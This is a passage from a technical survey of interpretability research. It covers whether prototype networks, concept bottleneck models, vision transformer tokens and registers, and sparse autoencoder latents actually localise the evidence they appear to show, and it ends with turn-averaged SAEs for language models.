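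The scores are a faithful explanation because the model computes the prediction from them alone. The boxes play no part in the prediction and depend on a premise that Chen and colleagues state in passing, that a patch of the feature map "will correspond to some prototypical image patch".

The training objective does not enforce this premise. The score takes the maximum over cells. The two other training terms pull cells towards prototypes of the right species and push them away from the others, and they also depend only on the nearest cell. If the network rearranged its 49 cells in some fixed order, every score and prediction would stay the same, but the boxes would move. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* with a network that swaps the rows and columns of its feature map.

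### What a cell can depend on

Ordinary convolutional networks don't shuffle their cells, so the more serious problem is the size of the receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues wrote an algorithm that computes it exactly for every unit of a network. In most of the backbones that earlier prototype networks used, the average receptive field of a cell was 100% of the image. The smallest average, in VGG19, was about 70%. A box around a bird's head may therefore show only a small part of what the similarity score depends on.

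A large receptive field only shows that distant pixels can influence a cell. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested how much they do. For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew its box using the top 10% of values. They then followed the gradient for 40 steps to search for small changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the score. The search would fail if the box contained every pixel that affected the score.

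The benchmark has four measures. Location change is one minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's score. Rank change is the number of additional prototypes of other species that now outscore it. The fourth measure is the loss of accuracy. Three of the models in the table are later variants of ProtoPNet.

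| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Activation change is the best evidence here. If each cell depended on only a small patch of the image, changes outside the box could hardly lower the similarity inside it. They could still move the box by altering the rest of the similarity map, so some location change is compatible with perfectly local cells. The search looks for the worst case, so natural variation in the background may matter less. Even so, the 23.7% fall in activation shows that ProtoPNet's score depends on pixels that its explanation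 leaves out. Wide receptive fields are a likely reason, since the fall was only 7.0% when Sacha and colleagues used VGG16, a backbone with narrower ones.

The last row of the table shows their remedy. They covered random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. They also penalized any difference between the similarity map of the full image and the map of the same image with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out. Random covering alone cut the activation change to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%, so at least some of the dependence on surroundings did not help the classifier. Such retraining can reduce the dependence but does not guarantee that it is gone.

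### Smaller receptive fields and what they cost

Ruling it out requires a backbone whose cells have small receptive fields. Carmichael and colleagues' network, PixPNet, uses backbones cut off at an intermediate layer. It also replaces the enlarged grid with a map that assigns each cell's similarity to that cell's receptive field and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. To test the maps, they started from random noise and restored the image's pixels in the order each map ranked them, until the prototype's score recovered. For a network with an average receptive field of 9.7% of the image, the new map needed 13% of the pixels and the old one 84%.

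Accuracy on uncropped CUB photographs rose with the receptive field:

| Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.7% of the image | 75.3% |
| 52.5% | 79.8% |
| 70.4% | 80.1% |
| 100% | 81.8% |

Carmichael and colleagues present PixPNet as the only prototype network that truly localizes object parts, and say it does so without sacrificing accuracy, but no single version in the table does both. In the most accurate version, a cell's receptive field covers the whole image on average. The version that could plausibly isolate a wing is 6.5 points less accurate, though the versions also have different backbones, so the receptive field may not account for the whole difference.

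Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *This actually looks like that*, went further on medical images. Their Proto-BagNet uses BagNet, a backbone whose feature-map cells each have a receptive field of 33 by 33 pixels, compared with the 427 by 427 they give for ResNet-50. The task was to find drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, in scans of 496 by 496 pixels. Proto-BagNet classified 96.8% of the 498 test scans correctly and ProtoPNet 99.8%, or 16 errors against one. Proto-BagNet missed 6.0% of the scans with drusen, and ProtoPNet missed 0.4%. Djoumessi and colleagues call the performance comparable, but the difference in missed cases might matter to a clinic that screens patients.

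They gained an explanation that passed a strict test. When they blanked out everything except the five patches most similar to each prototype, the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well the model separates diseased from healthy scans, changed by only 0.0002. In the 40 images where an ophthalmologist had marked the drusen, 84% of the patches highlighted for the disease prototypes contained drusen.

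Small receptive fields make the picture of a prototype accurate, but they also limit the model to concepts that fit into a small patch. Drusen fit into a 33 by 33 patch, but some concepts need the whole image. Each prototype's score depends on the best-matching patch, or on the best five in Proto-BagNet. Two images composed of the same patches in different arrangements would get the same scores, so the model cannot represent the arrangement. With max pooling, one spot gives the same score as ten identical ones. A prototype also could not measure mean brightness, the diffuse cause from the previous section. It could at most detect that some patch has a certain brightness.

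Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Beyond Patches* that fixed patches are too small for many useful attributes. Their model learns regions of varying shape, such as the whole grille of a car. But it finds these regions on a ResNet-50's feature map, so treating the outlined part of the image as the source of the evidence again requires ProtoPNet's premise.

### Locality as a property of the data

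A concept bottleneck model works in two stages:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the image x. The second, f, often a single linear layer, predicts the class from those concepts alone. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes a further implicit assumption that such models locate concepts in the image as well as detect them.

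Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, turn this assumption into a definition. For concept j and image x with m input features, such as pixels, the local region

L_j(x) ⊆ {1, …, m}

is a minimal set of features from which one can fully predict whether the concept is present. Locality in this sense is a property of the data set. A model respects it if changes outside L_j(x) leave its prediction for concept j alone.

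When concepts are correlated, more than one minimal set can satisfy the definition. If the birds with red heads in a data set are exactly the birds with red tails, the head pixels fully predict "red tail" and satisfy the definition as well as the tail pixels do. Raman and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by using the annotated position of the part that the concept names.

### Concept predictors that respond to the wrong region

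Raman and colleagues' cleanest experiment used artificial images with up to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so no shape gave a clue to any other. All the models learned the concepts perfectly. The researchers then altered everything outside a given shape to change the prediction for that shape as much as possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper convolutional networks did worse even when the receptive field stayed the same size, so receptive field size does not explain the failure in this case.

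Such a search can produce images unlike any the model would be given in use. Raman and colleagues therefore also masked regions of images and measured how much the prediction for a concept changed. The next table compares the standard bottleneck with the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. COCO is a dataset of images of everyday scenes, with concepts such as "bowl".

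| Images | Model | Concept's own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the artificial shapes, the standard model mostly used the right region, even though the adversarial search could move its predictions almost from one extreme to the other. Vulnerability to an attack is therefore weak evidence about what a model normally relies on. Masking and adversarial search also rank the models differently. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because the search moved their predictions less (0.72 against 1.00), but under masking the CEM barely distinguished the right shape from the wrong one.

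On the bird photographs, the choice of which part to mask made almost no difference. In one example, hiding the tail did not change the model's prediction of the tail's colour.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) varied only the receptive field. Each concept's score was the highest similarity between any cell and a learned concept vector, much as in ProtoPNet. They then trained a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores.

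| Backbone | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet, 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet, 17 by 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet, 9 by 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

For comparison, the best classifier trained on human annotators' concept labels for each image identified the species 37.5% of the time. Those labels are noisy, so this is not an upper limit. The ResNet-50 scores still carried far more information about the species than the labels did, and most of that extra information disappeared when each cell's receptive field was limited to a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the backbone may alter more than the receptive field.

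Small receptive fields did not ensure that the models used the right part of the bird. On CUB, researchers usually train with class-level labels, which give every image of a species the same list of concepts. With these labels, the patch that set the score lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, even though the test included only parts visible in the photograph. The model was predicting concepts about other parts from the head, which identifies the species well. When the researchers trained on labels for individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%, though for tails and legs they were still below 10%. A small receptive field thus makes this substitution easy to detect, but whether it happens depends largely on the labels.

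Another approach is to train the model to use the right region of the image for each concept. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this without human concept labels. A language model lists the concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, compares each concept with patches of the image. The bottleneck uses these scores to learn one prototype per concept. An additional loss then pushes the map of each cell's influence on a concept towards the map of each cell's similarity to that concept's prototype.

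On CUB, the area Grad-CAM highlighted for a concept included the right part 72% of the time in the new model, compared with 65% and 54% in two earlier models that also work without human labels. Its species accuracy was 75.2%, between those of the two earlier models. But the influence map in the training loss follows the same formula as Grad-CAM, apart from the final ReLU, so the model was trained on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Deletion is a more independent test. When Jeon and colleagues blacked out the part a concept names, the new model kept 79% of the concept's score, compared with 87% and 90% for the others. The larger drop is an improvement, but most of the score still came from outside the named part.

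### Whether using context is a mistake

To match class-level labels, a concept bottleneck model often has to infer attributes of parts that are hidden in the image. It isn't obvious that this is a fault, since people who see only the front half of a familiar bird can often say what colour its tail is. Saralajew and colleagues found that class-level labels match the annotations of individual images for only about 82% of image and concept pairs, partly because many labelled parts are hidden. A model whose predictions reflected only what is visible could not get far above 82% concept accuracy, but standard bottlenecks reach about 95%.

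Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about how well context alone can do. Suppose the model already knows some concepts perfectly, and s of their values serve as clues to a further concept. Each clue is right with probability at least 1 − α and occurs with probability at least β. Then some predictor that never looks for the further concept has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if clues occur independently. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. So high concept accuracy is poor evidence that a model has learned to recognize the concept itself.

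Whether a score should rely on context depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Suppose 90% of the black-headed birds in a data set have black tails. If the score is the probability that the bird has a black tail, it should be 0.9 for a black-headed bird whose tail is out of view. If the tail is visible and white, that direct evidence should override the context, and the score should drop to nearly zero.

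Masking cannot test this, because it removes the direct evidence, and a perfect reasoner would also keep a high score for a masked tail. Painting the tail a different colour would be more informative. The head substitution that Saralajew and colleagues found is harder to defend, because the parts were visible. The score is a maximum over patches, so a visible belly contributes nothing to it when the head scores higher.

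Raman and colleagues respond to the defence of context by arguing that relying on context makes concept predictions less robust and blurs the separation between concepts and labels that makes the explanation useful. Saralajew and colleagues give a practical example. If the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species, the second stage learns to treat it as evidence of the species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the score then enters a number that means something different from what the second stage learned. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some additional information can be harmless, or even necessary, when the list of concepts is too short to determine the class, but they want researchers to identify its source before crediting the concepts with the accuracy.

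These arguments concern concepts that occupy only part of the input. For a global concept, Raman and colleagues set L_j(x) equal to all m features. No feature then lies outside the region, so every predictor respects locality, and they leave such concepts out of their study. This is consistent, but no predictor can fail the test on the concepts that most challenge the locality assumption. A predictor of overall brightness that used only one corner of the image would pass. Detecting this error would require checking that the prediction responds to every part of the region.

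## Vision transformer patches that carry information about the whole image

Designers can keep a convolutional network's receptive fields small if they accept some loss of accuracy. But in an ordinary vision transformer, every token can use information from the whole image from the first layer, so its vector doesn't necessarily describe the patch at its position.

### How attention separates position from content

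A vision transformer might cut a 224 by 224 image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and add a code for the patch's position to each patch's vector. Most designs also include a class token, which belongs to no patch and whose final vector represents the whole image. In each attention head, token i receives

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a linear function of token j's vector, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The model computes these weights from the tokens' vectors, and nothing in the formula favours neighbouring patches.

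Suppose a head gives all patches equal weight, and one entry of vⱼ is the brightness of patch j. The head then writes the mean brightness of the image into every token. After a single layer, each token has its own copy of a property that depends on all the pixels.

The residual stream also carries each token's original content forward, so a token in a late layer may still mostly represent its own patch. The architecture does not guarantee this, so it depends on training.

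### High-norm tokens and registers

The clearest early evidence that tokens can lose their local content came from the poor performance of LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, on the features of the image model DINOv2. LOST had worked well on the features of DINOv2's predecessor, DINO. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in DINOv2's attention maps, which show how much weight the class token gives to each patch. A few isolated patches, often in plain background, received very large weights.

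The tokens at these patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. At the input, their patches were nearly identical to neighbouring patches.

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes on single tokens. For classification, they represented each image by one randomly chosen token of the given kind.

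| Probe | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Bird species (CUB), accuracy | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A token over a patch of empty sky can thus identify a car elsewhere in the photograph almost as well as the class token can. Darcet and colleagues infer that large models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. An ordinary token picked at random still predicts the ImageNet class 65.8% of the time, although many patches show only background, so mixing is probably not limited to the 2.37%.

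To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added registers, which are extra tokens that start from learned values and belong to no patch. The model discards them at the output. Models trained with four registers no longer had high-norm patch tokens, and their attention maps looked clean. On one set of photographs, LOST's success rate with DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

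Jiang and Dravid (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a small set of neurons. They shifted those neurons' activations into an extra, untrained token when the model runs, and got results comparable to those of trained registers without retraining the model.

### What a clean attention map leaves out

Removing the odd spots from a map does not make it a map of the evidence. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examine what they call the patch integration assumption, the idea that the class token's output is a weighted average of local patch features. With registers, the attention output in the last layer has two parts:

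o = Σ_{patches} aᵢ vᵢ + Σ_{registers} aⱼ vⱼ

An attention map over the image shows only the weights in the first sum. To measure how much each sum matters, Lappe and Giese set the weights of one group to zero in the last layer and used centred kernel alignment to compare the resulting output with the original. This measure is high when two sets of vectors place the same images at similar relative distances.

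In the small and base versions of DINOv2 (21 million and 86 million parameters), the patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the large and giant versions (300 million and 1.1 billion), they no longer did, and in the giant version the registers alone came closer to the output than the patches did. For one photograph with a clean, plausible map, the patch part and the full output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092, so they were practically unrelated. Lappe and Giese note that not all images are this extreme.

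The giant model without registers violates the assumption in a different way. Its class token already holds nearly the final answer before the last layer, and the residual stream carries that answer forward, so the patches add only small corrections.

Large models still use the image, because their registers and class tokens get image content from patches in earlier layers. A last-layer map doesn't show those transfers. The good result for small models is also weaker than it looks, because it establishes only that the output is an average of the final patch tokens, and those tokens have been exchanging information since the first layer.

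### Background tokens with foreground content

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that high norms are a symptom. They score each patch by the cosine similarity between its final vector and the vector for the whole image. Their Point-in-Box measure is the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the annotated box around the object. They used ResNets, which are convolutional, for comparison.

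| Training | ResNet | Transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Images only (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |
| Images and captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Adding registers removed the high norms but slightly lowered the scores, and the DINO transformer scored poorly even though it had no high-norm tokens. High norms therefore can't be the root cause of the misplaced scores. It is harder to judge how bad the scores are, because a randomly chosen patch would also fall inside the box fairly often when the object fills much of the photograph.

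Shi and colleagues blame lazy aggregation, their term for a model building its overall representation of an image from background tokens. The model can predict the training label this way because the label describes the whole image without marking the object, most patches are background, and global attention lets information about the object spread into them.

In their most informative experiment, Shi and colleagues hid patches of the input and ran the model again. Hiding more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Hiding the lowest-scoring 70% cut accuracy by up to 60%. The result fits better with background tokens storing information copied from the object than with the paper's description of the background as a shortcut. A model that relied on the background's appearance should lose accuracy when the background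 is hidden.

Results from restricting attention support their account of how the information spreads. When every layer of a small transformer could attend only within local windows, Point-in-Box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches, which reduce the share of background tokens, had a similar effect, though they also make the image coarser.

The paper's remedy changes how the model forms its overall vector. For each channel (one entry of the token vectors), it averages only the patches whose values change least when a filter smooths each token's vector along its channels. This raised Point-in-Box to 55.1% for the model trained with labels and 69.7% for DINO, and it also removed the high norms. It is less clear why this works, because the order of channels in an ordinary transformer is arbitrary and smoothness along them has no obvious connection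 to the foreground. However, a network trained with the filter can adapt to it.

### Which findings carry over to other models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 experiments and confirmed the main results for the giant DINOv2, but several claims did not generalize. In the large DINOv2, a patch can dominate the attention map without having a high norm, so the two anomalies are distinct. Model size alone does not determine whether high-norm tokens appear, since small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3 (a model trained on labels) have them, while the small and base DINOv2 do not.

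For the probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues called the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model "outliers", even in models without a distinct high-norm group. The table gives ImageNet accuracy from a single token. Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers, which process the image at several resolutions.

| Model | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% |
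| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

In PVT, outlier tokens carry less global information than ordinary tokens, the reverse of the original claim. The claim that outliers occur in redundant patches also fails there, since they resemble their neighbours no more than other tokens do. In Swin, the difference in resemblance is marginal. Outliers can also retain local information. In Swin, their pixels can be reconstructed more accurately than those of ordinary tokens, and in PVT a probe predicts their position with 100% accuracy, although this would be trivial if the outliers always occur in the same cell.

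The evidence on position is mixed even among the plain transformers. In DeiT3, position predictions from outlier tokens were exactly right slightly less often than those from ordinary tokens, but they were closer on average. The safest generalization is that you can't tell what a token contains from its norm without probing that particular model.

### What registers hold

One reason to be cautious about norms is that they can distort similarity measures. In the giant DINOv2, the register with the highest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. Lappe and Giese found that a few enormous entries produce this figure, so it doesn't show that the register lacks information specific to each image. The model normalizes the vector before attention, which shrinks those entries, so the others can still matter. Some registers may be nearly empty, however. *Registers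 Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that, in transformers that generate images, probes on the highest-norm registers identified the class only about 2% of the time, compared with 90% for some other registers.

Registers seem especially suited to carrying properties that don't occupy a compact region of the image. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and found register-specific latents for illumination and motion blur. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) tested this with linear probes. The average of all patch tokens explained 73.5% of the variance in an image's mean colour, and adding four registers raised this to 82.0%. When they trained a decoder to rebuild images from the registers alone, it recovered some colour and texture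 but lost most objects. The probes measure only how easily colour can be read out linearly, so the patches may contain the same information in another form.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different view of the high-norm tokens. They trained separate SAEs on registers and on high-norm patches, then had a vision-language model caption the image patches that most activated each latent. The captions named high-level concepts for register latents, but mostly described texture and background for high-norm latents. The contrast held when they projected the activations into the space of CLIP, an image-and-text model. Deleting the five most active register latents lowered the similarity of the model's representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for high-norm latents.

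This is weak evidence against the storage account. The experiments used layer 8 of the small DINOv2, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real high-norm tokens. Deleting the five least active register latents did almost as much damage (47.05%), so the meaning of the latents hardly mattered. The captions have a more basic problem, because a caption of a patch over a plain wall will describe a wall even if the patch's token stores information about a dog.

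Another of their ablations suggests that the registers encode information redundantly. Replacing one register with its average changed almost nothing, but replacing a second caused a drop of about 0.50.

### Latents that fire away from their evidence

The captioning problem affects SAEs on image patches in general. Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the patches where it is most active. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) shows this method failing in the vision transformer CLIP ViT-L/14. One latent, named "Despair", is most active at a patch of bare floor, while the evidence is spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Another, "Yawning animal", is active at scattered, distant patches, and can be most active at an incidental one. Someone who looked only at these patches would be unlikely to name either latent correctly.

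It is uncertain how common non-local latents are. For an earlier version of *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) inspected the first 100 latents of each layer by hand. The few non-local latents before layer 9 were active only at the class token. The share of non-local latents peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. They counted a latent as non-local when its activations disagreed with an attribution map, so the count also depends on the map being right.

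Fel and colleagues found a more systematic displacement in DINOv2, where classification draws on "Elsewhere" latents that are active everywhere except on the target object. Anyone who named these latents from the patches where they are active would mistake them for background detectors.

Automatic evaluation can make the same error. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts a scoring method from language models. A captioning model describes each patch separately, and a language model infers a latent's concept from the captions and activations. The language model then uses that concept to predict each patch's activation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Given the correct label for "Despair", the language model would presumably predict high values at the pills and low values at the floor, so the score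 would penalize the correct label. Other metrics don't easily solve this problem, since Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard ones correlate neither with this score nor with one another.

### Labelling a latent by the pixels that drive it

Kim and colleagues propose to name a latent by its causes in the image. Since every token's theoretical receptive field is the whole image, they look for its effective receptive field, the part that actually influences the activation. For latent k on image I, they define an instance-specific version as

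iERF_k(I) = {(p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p ∈ I}

where z_k is the latent's activation and A is the attribution of patch p to it. In effect, this is an attribution map whose target is a latent instead of a class score. To compute A, they pass the activation backwards through the SAE and the transformer with AttnLRP, which adapts the backward method behind Achtibat and colleagues' split maps to attention.

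For "Despair", the resulting map marks the pills. Such maps can also explain latents at the class token, which have no patch to display. For one of these, "Green Image", the map marks green areas all over the scene.

Han and colleagues restored patches to a blank image in order of attribution and measured the area under the curve of the latent's activation. Across layers, the attribution maps generally beat a ranking by activation strength, and AttnLRP did best, with integrated gradients close behind. They report a modest gain even for local latents. This is good evidence that the method improves on looking at the active patches. But ranking by activation is a weak baseline for latents that fire in the wrong place, and the test does not measure whether a person can name the concept correctly.

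The maps for "Three", a latent in layer 22, mark three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. As in the apple example, no single map shows that the number matters, so the viewer has to infer this by comparing images. Adding a fourth object would test this more directly, because the activation should then fall. According to Han and colleagues, the "Despair" latent activates only when an image contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. A map can mark both, but it would look much the same if either were enough to activate the latent.

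### Causes without a compact region

The repair relies on attribution, so it also has trouble with causes that cover the whole image. Suppose a latent's activation equals the mean brightness of an image with N equally bright patches. Restoring any k of them on a black canvas recovers k/N of the activation. The area under the curve is therefore about one half for every order, and a correct map, a ranking by activation and a random order all score the same. If some patches are brighter than others, the map copies the image, as in the chest X-ray example.

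"Green Image" is an easier case because a person can see the colour in each marked area, but the map does not show whether the latent responds to the total amount of green, the average tint or the presence of a few green regions. Kim and colleagues do not claim formal causal identification, and they suggest strengthening the method with interventions.

Researchers can study whole-image properties by changing the representation directly. Drexlin and colleagues kept all the patch tokens of one image fixed, gradually replaced its registers with those of another image, and decoded the result. The decoded picture's brightness moved towards that of the second image in 19 of 20 trials, and a measure of sharpness did so in all 20. These trials show what the registers can change without attributing the change to any region of the image. But they used a separately trained decoder, so they do not establish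 that DINOv2 itself uses the registers in the same way.

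## Language-model concepts spread over many tokens

Some concepts in text, such as "this is a digit", apply to a single token, while others, such as the topic, the tone or the fact that an answer is wrong, apply to a whole passage. Most current language models let a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the vector for a reply's first token cannot contain information about how the reply actually ends. Later vectors can carry information about the passage, much as background tokens in a vision transformer can about a distant object. Researchers nevertheless usually train sparse autoencoders on these vectors one at a time.

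### How the training loss treats a passage

Summed over a text of T tokens, the basic SAE loss from the first section is

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − D zₜ‖² + λ‖zₜ‖₁ )

where xₜ is the model's activation vector at token t and zₜ holds the latents' activations there. No term involves two tokens. If we collected the vectors of a whole corpus and shuffled them, the loss of any given dictionary would stay the same. Nothing in it favours a latent that stays active throughout a passage over one that is active at scattered, unrelated tokens and reduces the error by the same amount.

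The loss can also suppress a faint but persistent signal. Suppose a property shifts every vector in a passage by c along one unit-length column of D, and nothing else varies in that direction. The activation that minimises (c − z)² + λz is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. If c is below λ/2, the latent therefore stays inactive at every token, however long the passage is. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using a penalty have a similar problem, because a faint latent can be left out at every token.

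Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express the same point in terms of probability. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable latents under a prior distribution, and because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λ‖zₜ‖₁)

This prior treats the latents at each token as independent draws from one distribution, which implies that the 500th token needs about as many active latents as the fifth. But in two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the vectors grew steadily along the text. They also found that the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the next token's vector. This mismatch makes passage-level latents harder to obtain, but not impossible, because data can override a prior.

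Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, derive a bias towards fixed words. They model an activation from a reasoning text as

h = a v + b g

where v is a direction shared by many such texts, for instance because they contain "wait", and g is random variation spread over n other directions. Even with a perfect dictionary of orthogonal directions, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from the size of each coordinate and sets the smaller ones to zero. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue drops only from 1 to 0.9. If n is 1,000, a typical coordinate of g is about 0.03, far below the cut-off of 0.1, and by their theorem less than 0.2% of that part's squared length survives on average. Ma and colleagues offer this as a motivation for experiments, since a real SAE learns its dictionary and might find better directions.

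### Labels based on the strongest tokens

As with image patches, naming latents by their strongest activations adds a second bias. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports that researchers have had language models summarise the top examples of millions of latents. These examples are often short. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each consists of the target token and up to 32 tokens before it, and the labeller must describe the latent in one sentence. If a latent tracked sarcasm that builds up over 300 tokens, the labeller would see only the last 33, and the most obvious similarity between the examples might be their final word.

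Published feature labels often describe words and syntax. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) cite "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences" and "Sentence endings or periods". They consider whether language models represent nothing deeper, but think a flaw in the methods is more plausible.

Searches for a particular concept can have the same bias. To find "reasoning" latents, Ma and colleagues followed earlier work in comparing reasoning texts with other texts. They scored each text by a latent's highest activation on any token, so one word was enough to produce a high score. The 100 latents whose scores differed most between the two kinds of text became candidates. For each candidate, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most strongly into texts without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, between 45% and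 90% of the candidates responded to the insertions. For the rest, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning texts that did not, and no latent passed all the tests.

The tests are strict, because a latent that responded to both "wait" and real backtracking would fail. They show that a latent's preference for reasoning texts is poor evidence that it represents reasoning, but the language model may still have such a representation.

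### Averaging a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a study from Anthropic, change the input of the SAE and leave its design alone. They take all the tokens T in one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and average their vectors:

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σₜ xₜ

The SAE then learns to minimise ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖², where enc computes the latents and dec turns them back into a vector. Der and colleagues compare the average to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slowly changing parts of a signal and removes the fast-changing ones. Much of a token's vector represents the current word and what comes next. These change from token to token, so they partly cancel out in the average, while a topic or style that shifts all the vectors in the same direction remains. The arithmetic is the same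 as for the diffuse encoding in the first section, with tokens as the places.

The turn-averaged SAE and a per-token SAE were trained on layer 19 activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using the assistant's turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, of which 128 were active per input on average. The data contained about 1.58 million turns and 266 million tokens, or about 168 tokens per turn. For a turn of average length, the per-token SAE produces about 21,500 latent activations and the turn-averaged SAE produces 128.

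Der and colleagues also built two hybrids. The nested SAE has one dictionary and the loss

Σₜ ‖dec(enc(xₜ)) − xₜ‖² + α‖dec_h(enc(x̄)) − x̄‖²

where dec_h uses only the first h latents, half of the dictionary in the main version, and α is 1. The first half has to reconstruct turn averages, while the whole dictionary has to reconstruct single tokens. The decoupled version consists of two separate SAEs, one for x̄ and one for each token's deviation from it. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the vectors.

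| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

An SAE that always returned a vector of zeros would have an error of 1, and the turn-averaged SAE does worse than that on single tokens. The per-token SAE's error of 0.355 on averages is also high, but this doesn't show that its latents lack passage-level content. Der and colleagues point out that an average of many vectors is unlike anything in this SAE's training data. The nested SAE's error is close to that of the better specialist in both columns.

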